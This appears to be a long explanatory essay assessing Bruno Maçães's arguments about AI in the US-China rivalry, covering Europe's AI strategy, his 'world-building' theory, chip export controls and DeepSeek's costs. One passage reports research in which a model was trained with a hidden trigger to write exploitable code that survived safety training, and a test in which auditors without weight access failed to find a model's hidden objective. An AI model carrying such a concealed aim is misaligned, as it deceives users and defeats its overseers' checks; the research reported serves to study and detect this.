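# Bruno Maçães on artificial intelligence and the rivalry between the United States and China

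## Who Maçães is and his early case that AI is the main conflict

Bruno Maçães is a Portuguese political scientist who writes about geopolitics. Since at least 2018 he has argued that the rivalry between the United States and China is above all a contest over artificial intelligence (AI), and that Europe has failed to notice.

Maçães came to AI from politics. According to the encyclopedia article *Bruno Maçães*, he studied law in Lisbon, wrote a doctorate at Harvard under the political philosopher Harvey Mansfield and advised Portugal's prime minister, Pedro Passos Coelho. He then served as the country's secretary of state for European affairs from 2013 to 2015. He later held fellowships at Renmin University in Beijing and at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, and is a senior adviser at Flint Global, a London consultancy, according to the Lowy Institute's *Bruno Maçães*. At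 Flint he advises large companies on geopolitics and technology, according to a conference profile, Devcon's *Bruno Macaes*. He also writes columns on these subjects for the New Statesman, a British weekly. In his first book, *The Dawn of Eurasia* (2018), he argued that the old line between Europe and Asia had disappeared. He then wrote books on China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, on American politics and on the pandemic, and in *World Builders* (2025) he put AI at the centre of the struggle between states.

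The AI systems now at issue are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and can then produce text, computer code or a plan of action. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them slightly after each poor prediction. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when someone asks it a question. Both take computing power, which means specialised chips and the electricity to run them. Some developers keep the parameters secret and sell access to the model. Others, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish them, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Models released this way are called open-weight models. In early 2018, when Maçães first made his case at length, hardly anyone outside the field had heard of language models, and AI meant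 systems that recognised speech and faces or played board games.

### The article of 2018

Maçães's case about AI draws on a view of China he had already formed. Western governments had assumed that other countries would come to resemble the West as they caught up with it. In *The World Is Eurasian*, a Berlin Policy Journal interview about his first book, Maçães said that China had caught up in technology and wealth without converging on Western politics, and that the two sides were still closely tied. He thought this made the world dangerous because each side could turn those ties, such as the internet and flows of information, into weapons. AI fits this view well because both sides need it and each wants to shape it.

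He applied it to AI in the spring of 2018, in Politico's *Europe’s AI delusion*. He argued, as he said he had before, that "the great conflict of our time" is over control of the next wave of technology, which is the spread of AI through the economy and the military. That January, Bremmer and Kupchan (2018), in *Risk 3*, had listed a "global tech cold war" among their consultancy Eurasia Group's top risks for the year. The Elcano Royal Institute's *A global Cold War over Artificial Intelligence* likewise described a race that would decide economic and military dominance. Maçães went further by turning the thesis into an indictment of Brussels, based on a chain of claims specific enough to check.

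Maçães's argument begins with a three-game match in May 2017, in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese professional Ke Jie at the board game Go. Strategists have long compared Go to war, and Maçães inferred that algorithms able to surpass a master at Go would soon be supreme in war. The inference is weak because war lacks the conditions that help a program master Go: fixed rules, a board that both players can see in full, and the chance to practise by playing millions of games with a clear winner.

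He also presented the match as the moment Beijing understood what was at stake, because China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan less than two months later. But a national plan with targets for 2030 probably took longer than that to write. Hass and Balin, in *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, treat AlphaGo's March 2016 win over the South Korean champion Lee Sedol as the trigger. This small correction doesn't undermine his point about Chinese urgency.

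Maçães took his most concrete figures from the plan. By 2030 China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry producing more than 1 trillion renminbi a year (about $150 billion) and related industries producing more than 10 trillion. Those targets are still four years away, and "AI-related" output is so loosely defined that a government could probably declare success under most outcomes. In December 2017 the industry ministry also set a goal of mass-producing, by 2020, chips for neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. The record on that goal is mixed. Huawei launched such a chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it, and American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC the following year. Maçães took the goal as a sign of Chinese strength, but with hindsight chipmaking was where China was most vulnerable.

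At its furthest, the argument drew on the idea of a singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human ability, which Maçães reported that Chinese commentators had embraced. AI would then do the work of developing AI, with each generation speeding up the next, and human minds would be too slow for robotic warfare, so one side might win a devastating war within minutes. AI developing AI looked like science fiction to many readers in 2018 but no longer does. AI systems now write much of the code at the leading laboratories and carry out a growing part of the research, though people still direct it. The evidence so far points away from wars won in minutes. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies used drones on a large scale, yet the war dragged on for years and both were short of soldiers. This suggests that a war can be heavily automated and still be long, though it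 does not refute a forecast about machines beyond human ability.

### Whether data would decide the race

Maçães's claim about data has aged worst. He wrote that machine learning is as good as the amount of data it can use, whether that comes from drivers on the road, labelled photographs or recordings of speech. China had 700 or 800 million internet users and fewer rules on privacy, and he compared its wealth in data to the Gulf states' wealth in oil. As evidence that China was already benefiting from this data, he cited Andrew Ng, then head of research at the Chinese search company Baidu. When Microsoft announced in 2016 that its software recognised speech better than people do, Ng replied that Baidu had achieved this for Chinese a year earlier.

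Many informed people believed the same. GZERO Media (2017) cited figures from a white paper by Eurasia Group and the investment firm Sinovation Ventures showing that China had three times as many mobile phone users as the United States, ordered ten times as much food online and made fifty times the volume of mobile payments. This raised the question of whether Beijing would have an insurmountable advantage. The European Commission, which Maçães accused of losing touch with reality, made a similar point about Chinese data in a footnote to its strategy.

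In a largely admiring response to the article at the time, a columnist for the website UnHerd pointed out that American technology companies gather data from customers worldwide, while China's draw mainly on a protected home market. Facebook alone had more than two billion monthly users by then, well over twice the number of people online in China. So even if the quantity of data had been decisive, it is not clear that China would have had the advantage.

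A more serious problem is that the kind of data that matters has changed. A typical 2018 system for recognising faces or speech learns from examples that people have labelled, and a country with more users and cheaper labour can produce more of them. A language model doesn't need these labels, because the next word in any text serves as the correct answer. Its developers can therefore start with text from the public web, which is open to laboratories in any country and contains more English than Chinese. Having fifty times as many mobile payments does very little to improve such a model. Laboratories also increasingly train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, so the model generates much of its own practice material.

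Maçães's own opening example hinted at this. In October 2017, some months before he wrote, DeepMind described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used computing power in place of records of human games. It learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and it beat the earlier versions.

Later events fit this reading but cannot prove it. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, describes an America that leads in advanced chips and frontier AI and a China that is strong in manufacturing and large-scale use. If data had been decisive, China should have led in frontier AI. But China has also been short of the best chips, and a defender of the 2018 claim could say that the shortage cancelled out a real advantage in data. The change in method is stronger evidence against the claim, because it would hold even if both countries had the same chips. The American lead has not been large,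 either. In July 2026, UnHerd's *China is threatening America in the AI race* discussed reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released a model able to rival the leading American systems. Maçães was right to take China seriously as a competitor, though data was not the main reason to do so.

He did qualify his argument, writing that Europe and the United States would have to make up for their lack of data with better algorithms and more computing power. That is a fair description of what American companies went on to do. Data has kept its value in narrower fields, such as driving and robotics, where the useful recordings come from machines out in the world and nobody can collect them from the web.

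### The attack on Europe's strategy

Maçães directs most of his anger in the article at Brussels. He had read a draft of the AI strategy that the Commission planned to publish in late April 2018, and wrote that it had "almost nothing to do with reality". The draft covered threats before opportunities, and two of its 14 pages dealt with building up Europe's capacity in AI. The drafters noted that Europe was $90 billion a year short of what it needed to keep up with the United States in advanced manufacturing technologies, and then proposed $50 million for centres of excellence in AI. Maçães saw a charter on AI ethics as the core of the document. He concluded that the EU would reflect on AI while others led in it.

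The contrast between $90 billion and $50 million is effective but misleading. Agence Europe's *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy*, a report on a leaked draft, lists the €50 million for the centres alongside several larger sums: €200 million a year until 2020 through a partnership with industry, €250 million for research on social problems, and €14 billion in the EU budget after 2020. Maçães compared the smallest of these sums with a gap that covered far more than AI. His complaint still holds in a weaker form, since €14 billion over a seven-year budget is €2 billion a year, about a fortieth of the gap he cited.

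The final text, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), is harder to caricature because it opens with benefits, such as software that helps Danish emergency services recognise a cardiac arrest from a caller's voice, and lists capacity before ethics among its aims. The Commission promised about €1.5 billion for AI research by the end of 2020, an increase of around 70 percent, and hoped that governments and companies would bring the total to at least €20 billion. It also conceded much of Maçães's criticism. Private investment in AI in 2016 was between €2.4 and €3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €12.1 to €18.6 billion in North America, and the Commission warned that without a greater effort the EU might become a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere.

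In September 2018, Maçães told the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that Europeans had come to see technology as a force working against them (*Bruno Maçães on the Spirit of Adventure (Ep. 50)*, 2018). He said they had led the previous technological revolutions and now wanted to enjoy the results, but the income from old inventions would eventually dry up. He was also "pretty sure" that self-driving cars would be fully operational in China before the United States or Europe, because the Chinese state could override those who stood to lose. He was right that China would be ahead of Europe, but the American company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about two years before Chinese cities licensed a comparable one.

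Events since have mostly confirmed what Maçães said about Europe's weakness in AI. The EU wrote the world's first comprehensive AI law but still lacked the industry. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU’s AI Power Play*, called for more investment and for Europe to have its own digital infrastructure, much as Maçães had seven years earlier, but also warned that the EU's recent turn to deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and its credibility in setting norms. On that view, rules are an asset, whereas Maçães had treated them as a substitute for assets. Warnings about Europe's position have also become more urgent. Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026), in *Europe 2031*, call for the most ambitious policy agenda in Europe's post-war history and expect the continent to be sidelined without it. In a reply, *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, von Thun imagines a Europe that borrows hundreds of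 billions of euros to subsidise data centres for American companies, only for Washington to cut off its access to chips and cloud computing. Maçães has no answer to this in his article, where he asked whether Europe was spending enough but hardly considered who would own what the money bought.

### AI as the main conflict

By July 2025, Maçães's thesis was close to official doctrine in Washington, where the Trump administration titled its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, rejects that framing on the ground that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. This objection weakens the administration's position more than Maçães's. He needed to claim only that the struggle for control matters more than other struggles, and could accept that nobody wins it outright.

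The events of 2025 fit his argument less well. China sharply reduced its exports of critical minerals to most countries that year, and Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, concludes that this forced Washington to bargain over national security controls it had called non-negotiable. In Teer's account, Beijing moved the contest away from advanced technology and towards cheap components that every industry needs. A government that regarded AI as the great conflict of the age would presumably not have bargained over such controls unless it had no choice. One could reasonably reply that China used minerals as leverage in a contest that was still about technology, but this makes AI one stake in a wider industrial struggle, which is less than Maçães claimed.

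The 2018 version also has a gap unrelated to later events. It does not explain why control of AI should let one state set the terms on which others live. Maçães said that AI would bring more output and faster weapons, but steam power and electricity did too. He took up the question only later, and his answer in *World Builders* depends on who builds the models and hardly at all on who has the most data.

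## His claim that whoever builds the leading AI models sets the rules for others

In *World Builders*, Maçães (2025) argues that great powers now compete to build the world that other states live in, while keeping for themselves the ability to change its rules. He calls this world-building. Steam power and electricity changed what states could do, but the states that mastered them still fought over land and sea routes that nobody had made. In Maçães's theory, a leading AI model matters because it may become the most complete world yet built, and its builder would set the terms on which everyone else acts.

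### From territory to rules

He had sketched the theory in April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in *A War of World Building*, an essay for the American magazine City Journal. It starts with the word "geopolitics", which writers at the beginning of the twentieth century used for the struggle between states to control territory. In 1925 the German theorist Karl Haushofer insisted that the prefix "geo" tied politics to the soil. People still use the word for rivalry between states, though the rivalry is now often over telecommunication networks or technical standards. Maçães keeps the prefix but changes what it refers to. He argues that technology has rebuilt so much of the environment that the networks are now the territory, and that states compete to create it.

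This gives the builder power over others because no outside arbiter remains. Maçães argues that during the Cold War, Washington and Moscow both believed history would decide whose system was stronger, which helped limit the conflict. In a human-built world, the builder has fixed the rules in advance in its own favour, and other states may mistake them for the way things are. Maçães reserves the word "superpower" for states that fight over the rules, and compares all others to players of a video game that a superpower is coding.

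Faith in history is a doubtful explanation for Cold War restraint, since both sides also had good reason to fear annihilation. In Chapter Three of the book, Maçães gives nuclear weapons a larger role. He takes from the political scientist Robert Gilpin the idea of a hegemonic war, a war over who runs the international system. Dominant powers have nearly always replaced one another through such wars. A war of this kind would be suicidal between nuclear powers, and Maçães doesn't believe that Washington would let China overtake it peacefully under the existing rules. The remaining option is to build technology on such a scale that the rival has to operate within it.

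To explain how this power works, Maçães (2022), in *The New Geopolitics*, compares the international order to an operating system and the United States to its administrator, who has "root access", or permission to run any command and to alter the system itself. Hackers call this God Mode. The war in Ukraine provides a small example. The Pentagon secretly modified the rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire into Russia, which meant Washington had decided beforehand what Ukrainian soldiers could do with them.

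His larger example, the freezing of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, supports his claim less well. Reserves held abroad are entries in other central banks' computers, so Western governments could take them away without fighting. They hoped this would cause bank runs and capital flight. That July, Maçães himself pointed out that neither had happened, because the world still wanted Russian oil and gas, and a year of exports at the prices of the time would make up for the frozen money.

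Graham McAleer makes a similar point in *Empires of the Future* (2025), a review of the book in Kritik Bakış. Western governments tried to ensure that tankers carrying Russian crude could get insurance only if the oil sold for less than $60 a barrel. A few Western firms dominate marine insurance, so this looked like a way to control the oil trade, but Russia got round it with tankers of obscure ownership that switched off their transponders. McAleer concludes that much of the world hardly obeys state power at all, which is too strong for this case because Russia also had help from other states. According to a summary by the New Lines Institute, Maçães notes in his next book, *Exit*, that India, Indonesia and China took Russia's energy exports and that China supplied machinery. The episode still damages his theory, because the United States had more control over the world's financial system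 than any other state and Russia could trade around it.

### A model as a world

Maçães applied the theory to AI in February 2025, days after a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek had driven down American technology shares. In *The race to God Mode*, Maçães (2025) thinks of an AI model as more like the world a mind needs to act in, and rejects the usual picture of AI as an oracle, a mind that answers questions. A language model can produce a new Shakespearean sonnet about Taylor Swift, as long as the sonnet keeps to the patterns of human language. In *Masters of the Metaverse*, a part of *World Builders*, he adds that a model contains rules for generating content but no content of its own. (This is not quite right, since models can reproduce passages that occurred often in their training text.) The rules govern a virtual world as the laws of nature govern the physical one.

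He illustrates this with a 2023 Stanford experiment in which researchers used a language model to run 25 characters in a simulated town. The researchers only had to tell one character that she wanted to throw a party, and the characters passed on information, formed relationships and coordinated what they did without a script. Maçães infers that AI is the operating system of a virtual world. But the researchers had built the town as an ordinary game, and the model generated what the characters thought and did. The experiment supports the more modest claim that whoever trains a model influences the behaviour of everything that runs on it.

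Developers first shape a model by choosing the text it is trained on. In China, they can download an official collection of training text, the Chinese Basic Corpus, from the website of a cybersecurity association. In May 2024, the country's internet regulator presented a model trained on a fixed set of sources about Xi Jinping's doctrine. Developers can then fine-tune a model by training it further on thousands of examples of the behaviour they want. The effects of training are spread across the model's parameters, so there is no line of code that an outsider could find and delete to remove them.

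Developers can also add hidden instructions each time someone uses the model. Google did so in February 2024, when its Gemini system added words such as "diverse" to users' image requests without telling them. The company was trying to correct a real bias, since image generators had learned from their data to show nurses as women. But users who asked for an American Founding Father got a Native American man in a headdress, and those who asked for a pope got a woman.

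Maçães wrote that "there will never be a neutral model." He found DeepSeek's model plainly political. It would not answer questions about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square and, when pushed, gave the Chinese party line. He thought American models were no different. Some refused any question about Donald Trump, and those he tested gave very different answers about the rights of Israelis and the rights of Palestinians.

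It is hard to deny that AI models have a slant, but this does not prove much. Every model reflects a selection of text, just as every encyclopedia reflects a selection of topics. For Maçães's theory to hold, the slant must also serve the power behind the model, and his examples differ on this point. Since 2023 Chinese regulations have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek's silence on Taiwan reflects state policy. Gemini's image of a female pope served no obvious American interest. Users also noticed Gemini's mistakes almost at once, and Google suspended its generation of images of people that same month.

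### Whether a builder could hide an aim

Maçães is more worried about instructions that nobody notices. He expected 2025 to bring large numbers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, which would negotiate deals and attend meetings for people. Robots and perhaps whole companies would follow, all running on foundational models, his term for general models on which developers build other products. He argues that if one such model came to direct most social and economic activity, its builder could hide an aim in it so deeply that nobody else would ever know.

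Experiments support part of this. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The next year, an Anthropic team gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four groups of researchers to find it. The three groups with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. So Maçães goes too far when he writes that no one would ever know, but a foreign customer of a closed American model has the same limited access as the group that failed.

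In an interview for New Lines Magazine's *AI Is Transforming Geopolitics*, Maçães said that AI models will have geopolitical views, and that by 2035 these views will organise social and economic processes in subtle ways, down to how factories are run. He did not explain how a model's view about Taiwan, for example, would affect a production line. One possible route is an AI purchasing agent that slightly favours one country's suppliers across millions of orders. A firm that compares prices would have a fair chance of noticing this, but less chance of noticing a bias in decisions with no obviously right answer, such as where to build its next plant. The forecast has nine years to run, and even then a critic may find it hard to refute, because he calls the influence subtle and unpredictable.

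### Who controls a model after its release

God Mode requires that the builder can keep changing the rules. Open-weight models put this in doubt, because a downloaded copy stays the same until its user alters it. Some of the censorship in DeepSeek's own app came from a filter the company ran on top of the model. People who ran the model on their own computers reported that it answered questions the app had blocked, though its training often slanted the answers towards Beijing's position. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version retrained to discuss subjects the original avoided.

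The slant still matters, because most users will never retrain a model. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The agency is hardly neutral, and a test of Chinese government narratives can't detect whatever slant the American models have. But the finding fits Maçães's claim that a model carries its maker's choices.

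Maçães noticed DeepSeek's openness and thought it offered "some democratic possibilities", but he treated it mainly as a good way to spread a model around the world. He does not explore what the builder loses. A company that publishes its model's parameters gains users but gives up direct control of the model. It still influences users through the model's defaults and has some hold over those who wait for its next version, but this is much less power than God Mode.

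The company that builds a closed model keeps control of it, and the company's government can therefore interfere with that control. In June 2026, reports described an American order suspending foreign access to Anthropic's models. If the order worked as reported, it resembles the freezing of Russia's reserves, since a government would have cut foreigners off from a system they relied on. This power is blunter than the one Maçães describes, because users notice immediately when they lose access, whereas a builder in God Mode gains most when others take its rules to be natural.

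A government may also weaken this power by using it. In 2022, Maçães asked whether countries would keep holding dollar reserves that others could seize with the tap of a button. A foreign company choosing between renting an American model and downloading a Chinese one now faces much the same question, because no order from Washington can switch off a copy already on the company's own machines.

### Whether somebody has to win

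Maçães said of great powers, "You either rule or are ruled," at a talk in Delhi, according to ThePrint. He described a race between the United States and China to become the next hegemon, and expected the country that makes solar energy and AI work together to win. Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian foreign secretary who shared the stage, disputed the premise that a world order is needed to maintain some balance.

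*The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither side can dominate. This objection is stronger against Maçães's claim about rule-setting than against his 2018 thesis, because a theory of rulers and ruled requires that someone end up ruling. Some of his own remarks also count against a single winner. In the God Mode article he calls every foundational model an attempt to create a world, and he warns that a builder who leaves no place for others risks having someone else build a more general framework on top of its failed one. At present a company can easily use several models side by side and drop one when a better one appears. As long as it can, no builder sets the rules for it in any strong sense. That could change once the company has fitted its agents, data and procedures to a single model. Much of Maçães's argument depends on this kind of lock-in, but he mostly assumes it without demonstrating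 it.

The talks between Washington and Beijing on AI in late 2026 are also hard to reconcile with the slogan, because two governments that saw no option besides ruling or being ruled would have little to discuss. Maçães could fairly reply that when the two strongest AI powers negotiate, they are setting rules for countries excluded from the talks.

It is also unclear who would rule. Shelley, reviewing *World Builders* for the University Bookman, complains that Maçães rarely names the builders and doesn't make clear whether they are individuals or states. In one of his own examples, Maçães could not tell whether the Biden administration or SpaceX had decided in 2023 to restrict the use of the company's Starlink satellites for controlling Ukrainian drones. He also often treats a company's AI model as its country's, although Google wrote Gemini's hidden instructions and a hedge fund's offshoot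 trained DeepSeek's model. This is a fair approximation for China, where the state dictates what a public model may output, but for the United States its accuracy depends on how far the government is prepared to go in commanding its companies.

Shelley also objects that Maçães mixes description with advocacy and neglects human liberty. He thinks Maçães assumes that whoever wins will solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Maçães responds to the danger of total surveillance by suggesting that metadata targets a person's virtual avatar, so one could argue that the real person is left alone. Shelley is right to be unconvinced, because police who act on data about the avatar arrest the real person. Bruni (2025), reviewing *World Builders* for the Journal of Peace Research, admires the book's breadth but finds parts of it speculative, because its claims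 about limitless energy and migration to virtual worlds lack sufficient empirical support. The argument about AI is better supported than those claims, but its evidence mostly shows that models are biased. There is much less evidence that a biased model lets one state govern another.

Maçães has since described how such power should work, telling the Network State Conference in 2025 that power has to be decentralised and democratic, as quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Bruno Maçães*. He made proposals to match in *Exit*, a manifesto of the same year. He starts from Ibn Khaldun, the fourteenth-century North African historian who held that states rise through social cohesion and decay once success has dissolved it. Maçães reasons that if no order lasts, countries should stop trying to preserve one and agree on rules for how orders change.

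The New Lines Institute's summary gives two such rules. The first is that every country should be free to change, which forbids deliberate attempts to slow China's innovation. The second is that every country should be free to choose its alignments without coercion. Great powers would then have to win support every day with a better offer, like candidates in a democracy.

This is very different from "rule or are ruled", and it is a better answer to Shelley than anything in *World Builders*. It also conflicts with Maçães's 2022 conclusion that the power to make rules matters much more than their content. Somebody would have to enforce the two principles, and a state strong enough to do so could presumably bend them. Maçães calls for global deliberation on how to enforce them without a hegemon, but does not specify a mechanism.

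A country that is free to choose between AI models also needs a way to find out what their builders put into them, or it cannot choose sensibly. It would need access to the training data as well as the parameters, as the three successful groups had in Anthropic's experiment. DeepSeek publishes its parameters but not its training data, so it discloses more than the American companies that keep both secret.

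## Chips, export controls and what he drew from DeepSeek

DeepSeek trained the model it gave away on chips from Nvidia, an American company whose best products are made in Taiwan. Since 2022 the US government has tried to keep the most powerful of these chips out of China. Maçães argues in *World Builders* that this policy is based on a mistake, and after DeepSeek's success in January 2025 he wrote of new doubts about whether it could work.

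### How the controls work

Washington restricts both AI chips and the machines for making them. The controls reach well beyond American companies, because almost every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment or software, and the United States claims the right to license what such a factory produces. The first Trump administration tested this approach on Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign buyers that suppliers need a licence to sell to. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools.

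On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration applied the same method to all of China, a step that Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) liken to dropping an economic bomb. The new rules banned selling China the most powerful AI chips, as well as the tools, parts and design software that Chinese firms would need to make their own.

US export controls set numerical limits on chips, and Nvidia designed chips to fall just below them. The 2022 rule covered only chips that combined fast calculation with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, which calculates as fast as its flagship H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. In October 2023 Washington dropped the test of link speed, which put the H800 over the limit. Nvidia then released the H20, which the researcher Lennart Heim, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, describes as another chip made to fall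 just below the limit. It calculates at about a seventh of the H100's speed but has faster memory. The faster memory makes it good at inference, because a language model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces text, and this often takes longer than the calculations.

| Nvidia chip | Calculations per second (trillions) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
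|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | Ban from October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | Legal until April 2025, licences again from that summer |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | Ban until December 2025, then licences |

The second Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In August it granted Nvidia licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales, although the US constitution forbids taxes on exports, as Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* pointed out. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200 for a 25 percent cut. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) puts the H200 at almost six times the power of the H20, while International Intrigue's *Trump's China chip reversal* puts it at about ten times. According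 to Nvidia's figures, the H200 calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20, but its memory is only a fifth faster, so the December decision made more difference to training than to inference.

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains the reasoning behind the change. Biden's officials had set a fixed limit on chip performance and meant to keep it regardless of what Chinese companies could make themselves. Trump's officials argued that a fixed limit would hand the Chinese market to Huawei as soon as its chips reached that limit, so the limit should rise as Huawei improves. The H200 was better than any chip Huawei then sold, so the administration went further than this argument required.

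In 2026 American policy moved in both directions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export control bills in April, and the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smuggling, was also moving through Congress, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). A news report reposted on SemiWiki described a draft rule that would require companies to get American permission to ship AI chips to almost any country, though officials could still change or drop it.

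### What Maçães has written about them

Two months before the October 2022 rules, Maçães (2022) wrote in *The future world order will be decided by the war over semiconductors* that the fight over chips would matter more to the world order than the war in Ukraine. He described how a factory makes the best chips. Lasers vaporise droplets of molten tin, the plasma gives off extreme ultraviolet light, and mirrors smooth to the level of a single atom guide that light onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that do this. Each costs $150 million and has 100,000 parts. Maçães nevertheless thought that a state-backed firm in Shanghai might one day compete with ASML, and he called China's progress in memory chips "stupendous".

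*World Builders* compares chips to the straits and islands from which, according to the American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, a state could control the oceans. Maçães argues that chips offer the same kind of control over the virtual world, and he uses this to explain why the two countries can keep trading shoes and toys while they fight over semiconductors. He believes Washington introduced the 2022 export controls to forestall a clash over Taiwan, in which China could blockade the island and demand that TSMC make chips for Chinese companies. He offers no evidence that this was the intention, and officials themselves said they wanted to slow China's military.

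Maçães thinks chips may decide the contest and that Washington can't withhold them for long. In the summer of 2022 it emerged that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had produced a 7-nanometre chip without ASML's best machines, only two years after reaching 14 nanometres. He argues that sanctions helped. Chinese technology companies would normally buy the best foreign chips, which leaves a Chinese manufacturer with little reason to compete with TSMC. If they can't buy those chips, they spend their money on Chinese ones. He concludes that letting China have better chips now might keep it dependent on Western technology for longer.

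Maçães takes a second argument from Lu Feng, a Chinese political economist, who holds that a country with a market can develop the technology, but that technology leads nowhere without a market. On this view, the United States targeted the wrong thing with its 2022 rules. Maçães writes that shutting China out of markets, resources and foreign supply chains would almost certainly have worked better. He also accuses Washington of assuming there is only one route to advanced computing, and advises it to stay ahead instead of trying to slow China down.

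Trump's officials defended the 2025 chip sales with much the same argument about dependence. Maçães's book came out before those sales, and in it he also wrote that the strongest sanctions would be broader, so the similarity does not show that he supports the sales.

SMIC's later record partly supports Maçães's claim that there was another route, but that route was slower. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor, which surprised Washington. But without extreme ultraviolet light, a factory has to expose the same layer several times, which raises costs and spoils more chips. By the end of 2025, TSMC had begun mass production at 2 nanometres.

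### What DeepSeek's figures cover

In the God Mode article, Maçães reported DeepSeek's claims that it had trained its model for $6 million on 2,048 older and slower Nvidia chips. He added that many people found these numbers hard to believe but nobody had disproved them. The numbers come from DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 on V3, the general language model it then used to make R1, the reasoning model that alarmed investors. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek calculated the cost as $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. It stated that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. In September 2025 it put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

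The $6 million is therefore believable, but it covers only one successful training run, not the work that made the run possible. Maçães compared it with the total budgets of Western companies and the 50,000 chips reportedly used for GPT-5, a later and much larger project. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a closer comparison that January, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the previous year, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He argued that costs were falling fast enough each year to put V3 roughly on trend. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement, but the cost gap between comparable models was clearly much smaller than Maçães's comparison suggests.

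The chips were also better than "older and slower" implies. They were H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have slower links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links by setting aside part of each chip to manage the traffic. They also reduced the calculation needed with a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. American rules forced some of this ingenuity. But DeepSeek trained on chips that the first version of those rules allowed, so its success is weak evidence of how a Chinese company would do under a strict ban.

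Another reason Maçães gave for taking DeepSeek seriously was that its engineers had relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and is rewarded for right answers. He wrote that nobody had previously made the pure form work. DeepSeek did use the pure form in an experimental model, R1-Zero. To train it, DeepSeek gave its V3 model problems whose answers a computer could check, had it make a batch of attempts at each one, and adjusted its parameters to make the better attempts more likely. On problems from a hard American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

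But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, the model people used, DeepSeek started with thousands of worked examples and later added about 800,000 more, so R1 was not trained by reinforcement learning alone. The method was also not as new as Maçães thought. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go this way in 2017, and OpenAI had said in September 2024 that it trained its o1 model with large-scale reinforcement learning, though it kept the details secret. DeepSeek claimed only to be the first to show in open research that reinforcement learning alone could teach a model to reason. After DeepSeek published its method, every laboratory could read how to do it.

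He also suggested that if DeepSeek had learned from rival models as well, which OpenAI alleged, AI had begun to improve itself without relying on engineers. That conclusion was premature, because people still chose R1's problems and wrote the rules for marking them, and training on another model's answers mostly passes on abilities that model already has.

### Cheaper training and the value of chips

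Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent because investors reasoned that if a good model needs few chips, Nvidia will sell fewer. Maçães thought this plausible but countered that chips may become more valuable if better algorithms get more out of each one. He asked readers to imagine what DeepSeek could do with $100 billion worth of chips.

If the cost of training a given model falls by 90%, a company that only wants that model will spend a tenth as much. But one that wants the best model it can get will spend the same to train something ten times as large or for ten times as long, and may spend more if the results justify it. So the argument depends on whether extra computing power keeps producing better models that people will pay for. It did in 2025, and Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion that October, well above the $3.6 trillion peak that had seemed too high in January.

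DeepSeek was short of chips. Its chief executive said in 2024 that access to them was the company's biggest obstacle, according to *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*, a December 2025 opinion piece in The New York Times. When DeepSeek released a new model in late 2025, it admitted that the model trailed American ones and named limited computing power as the key reason.

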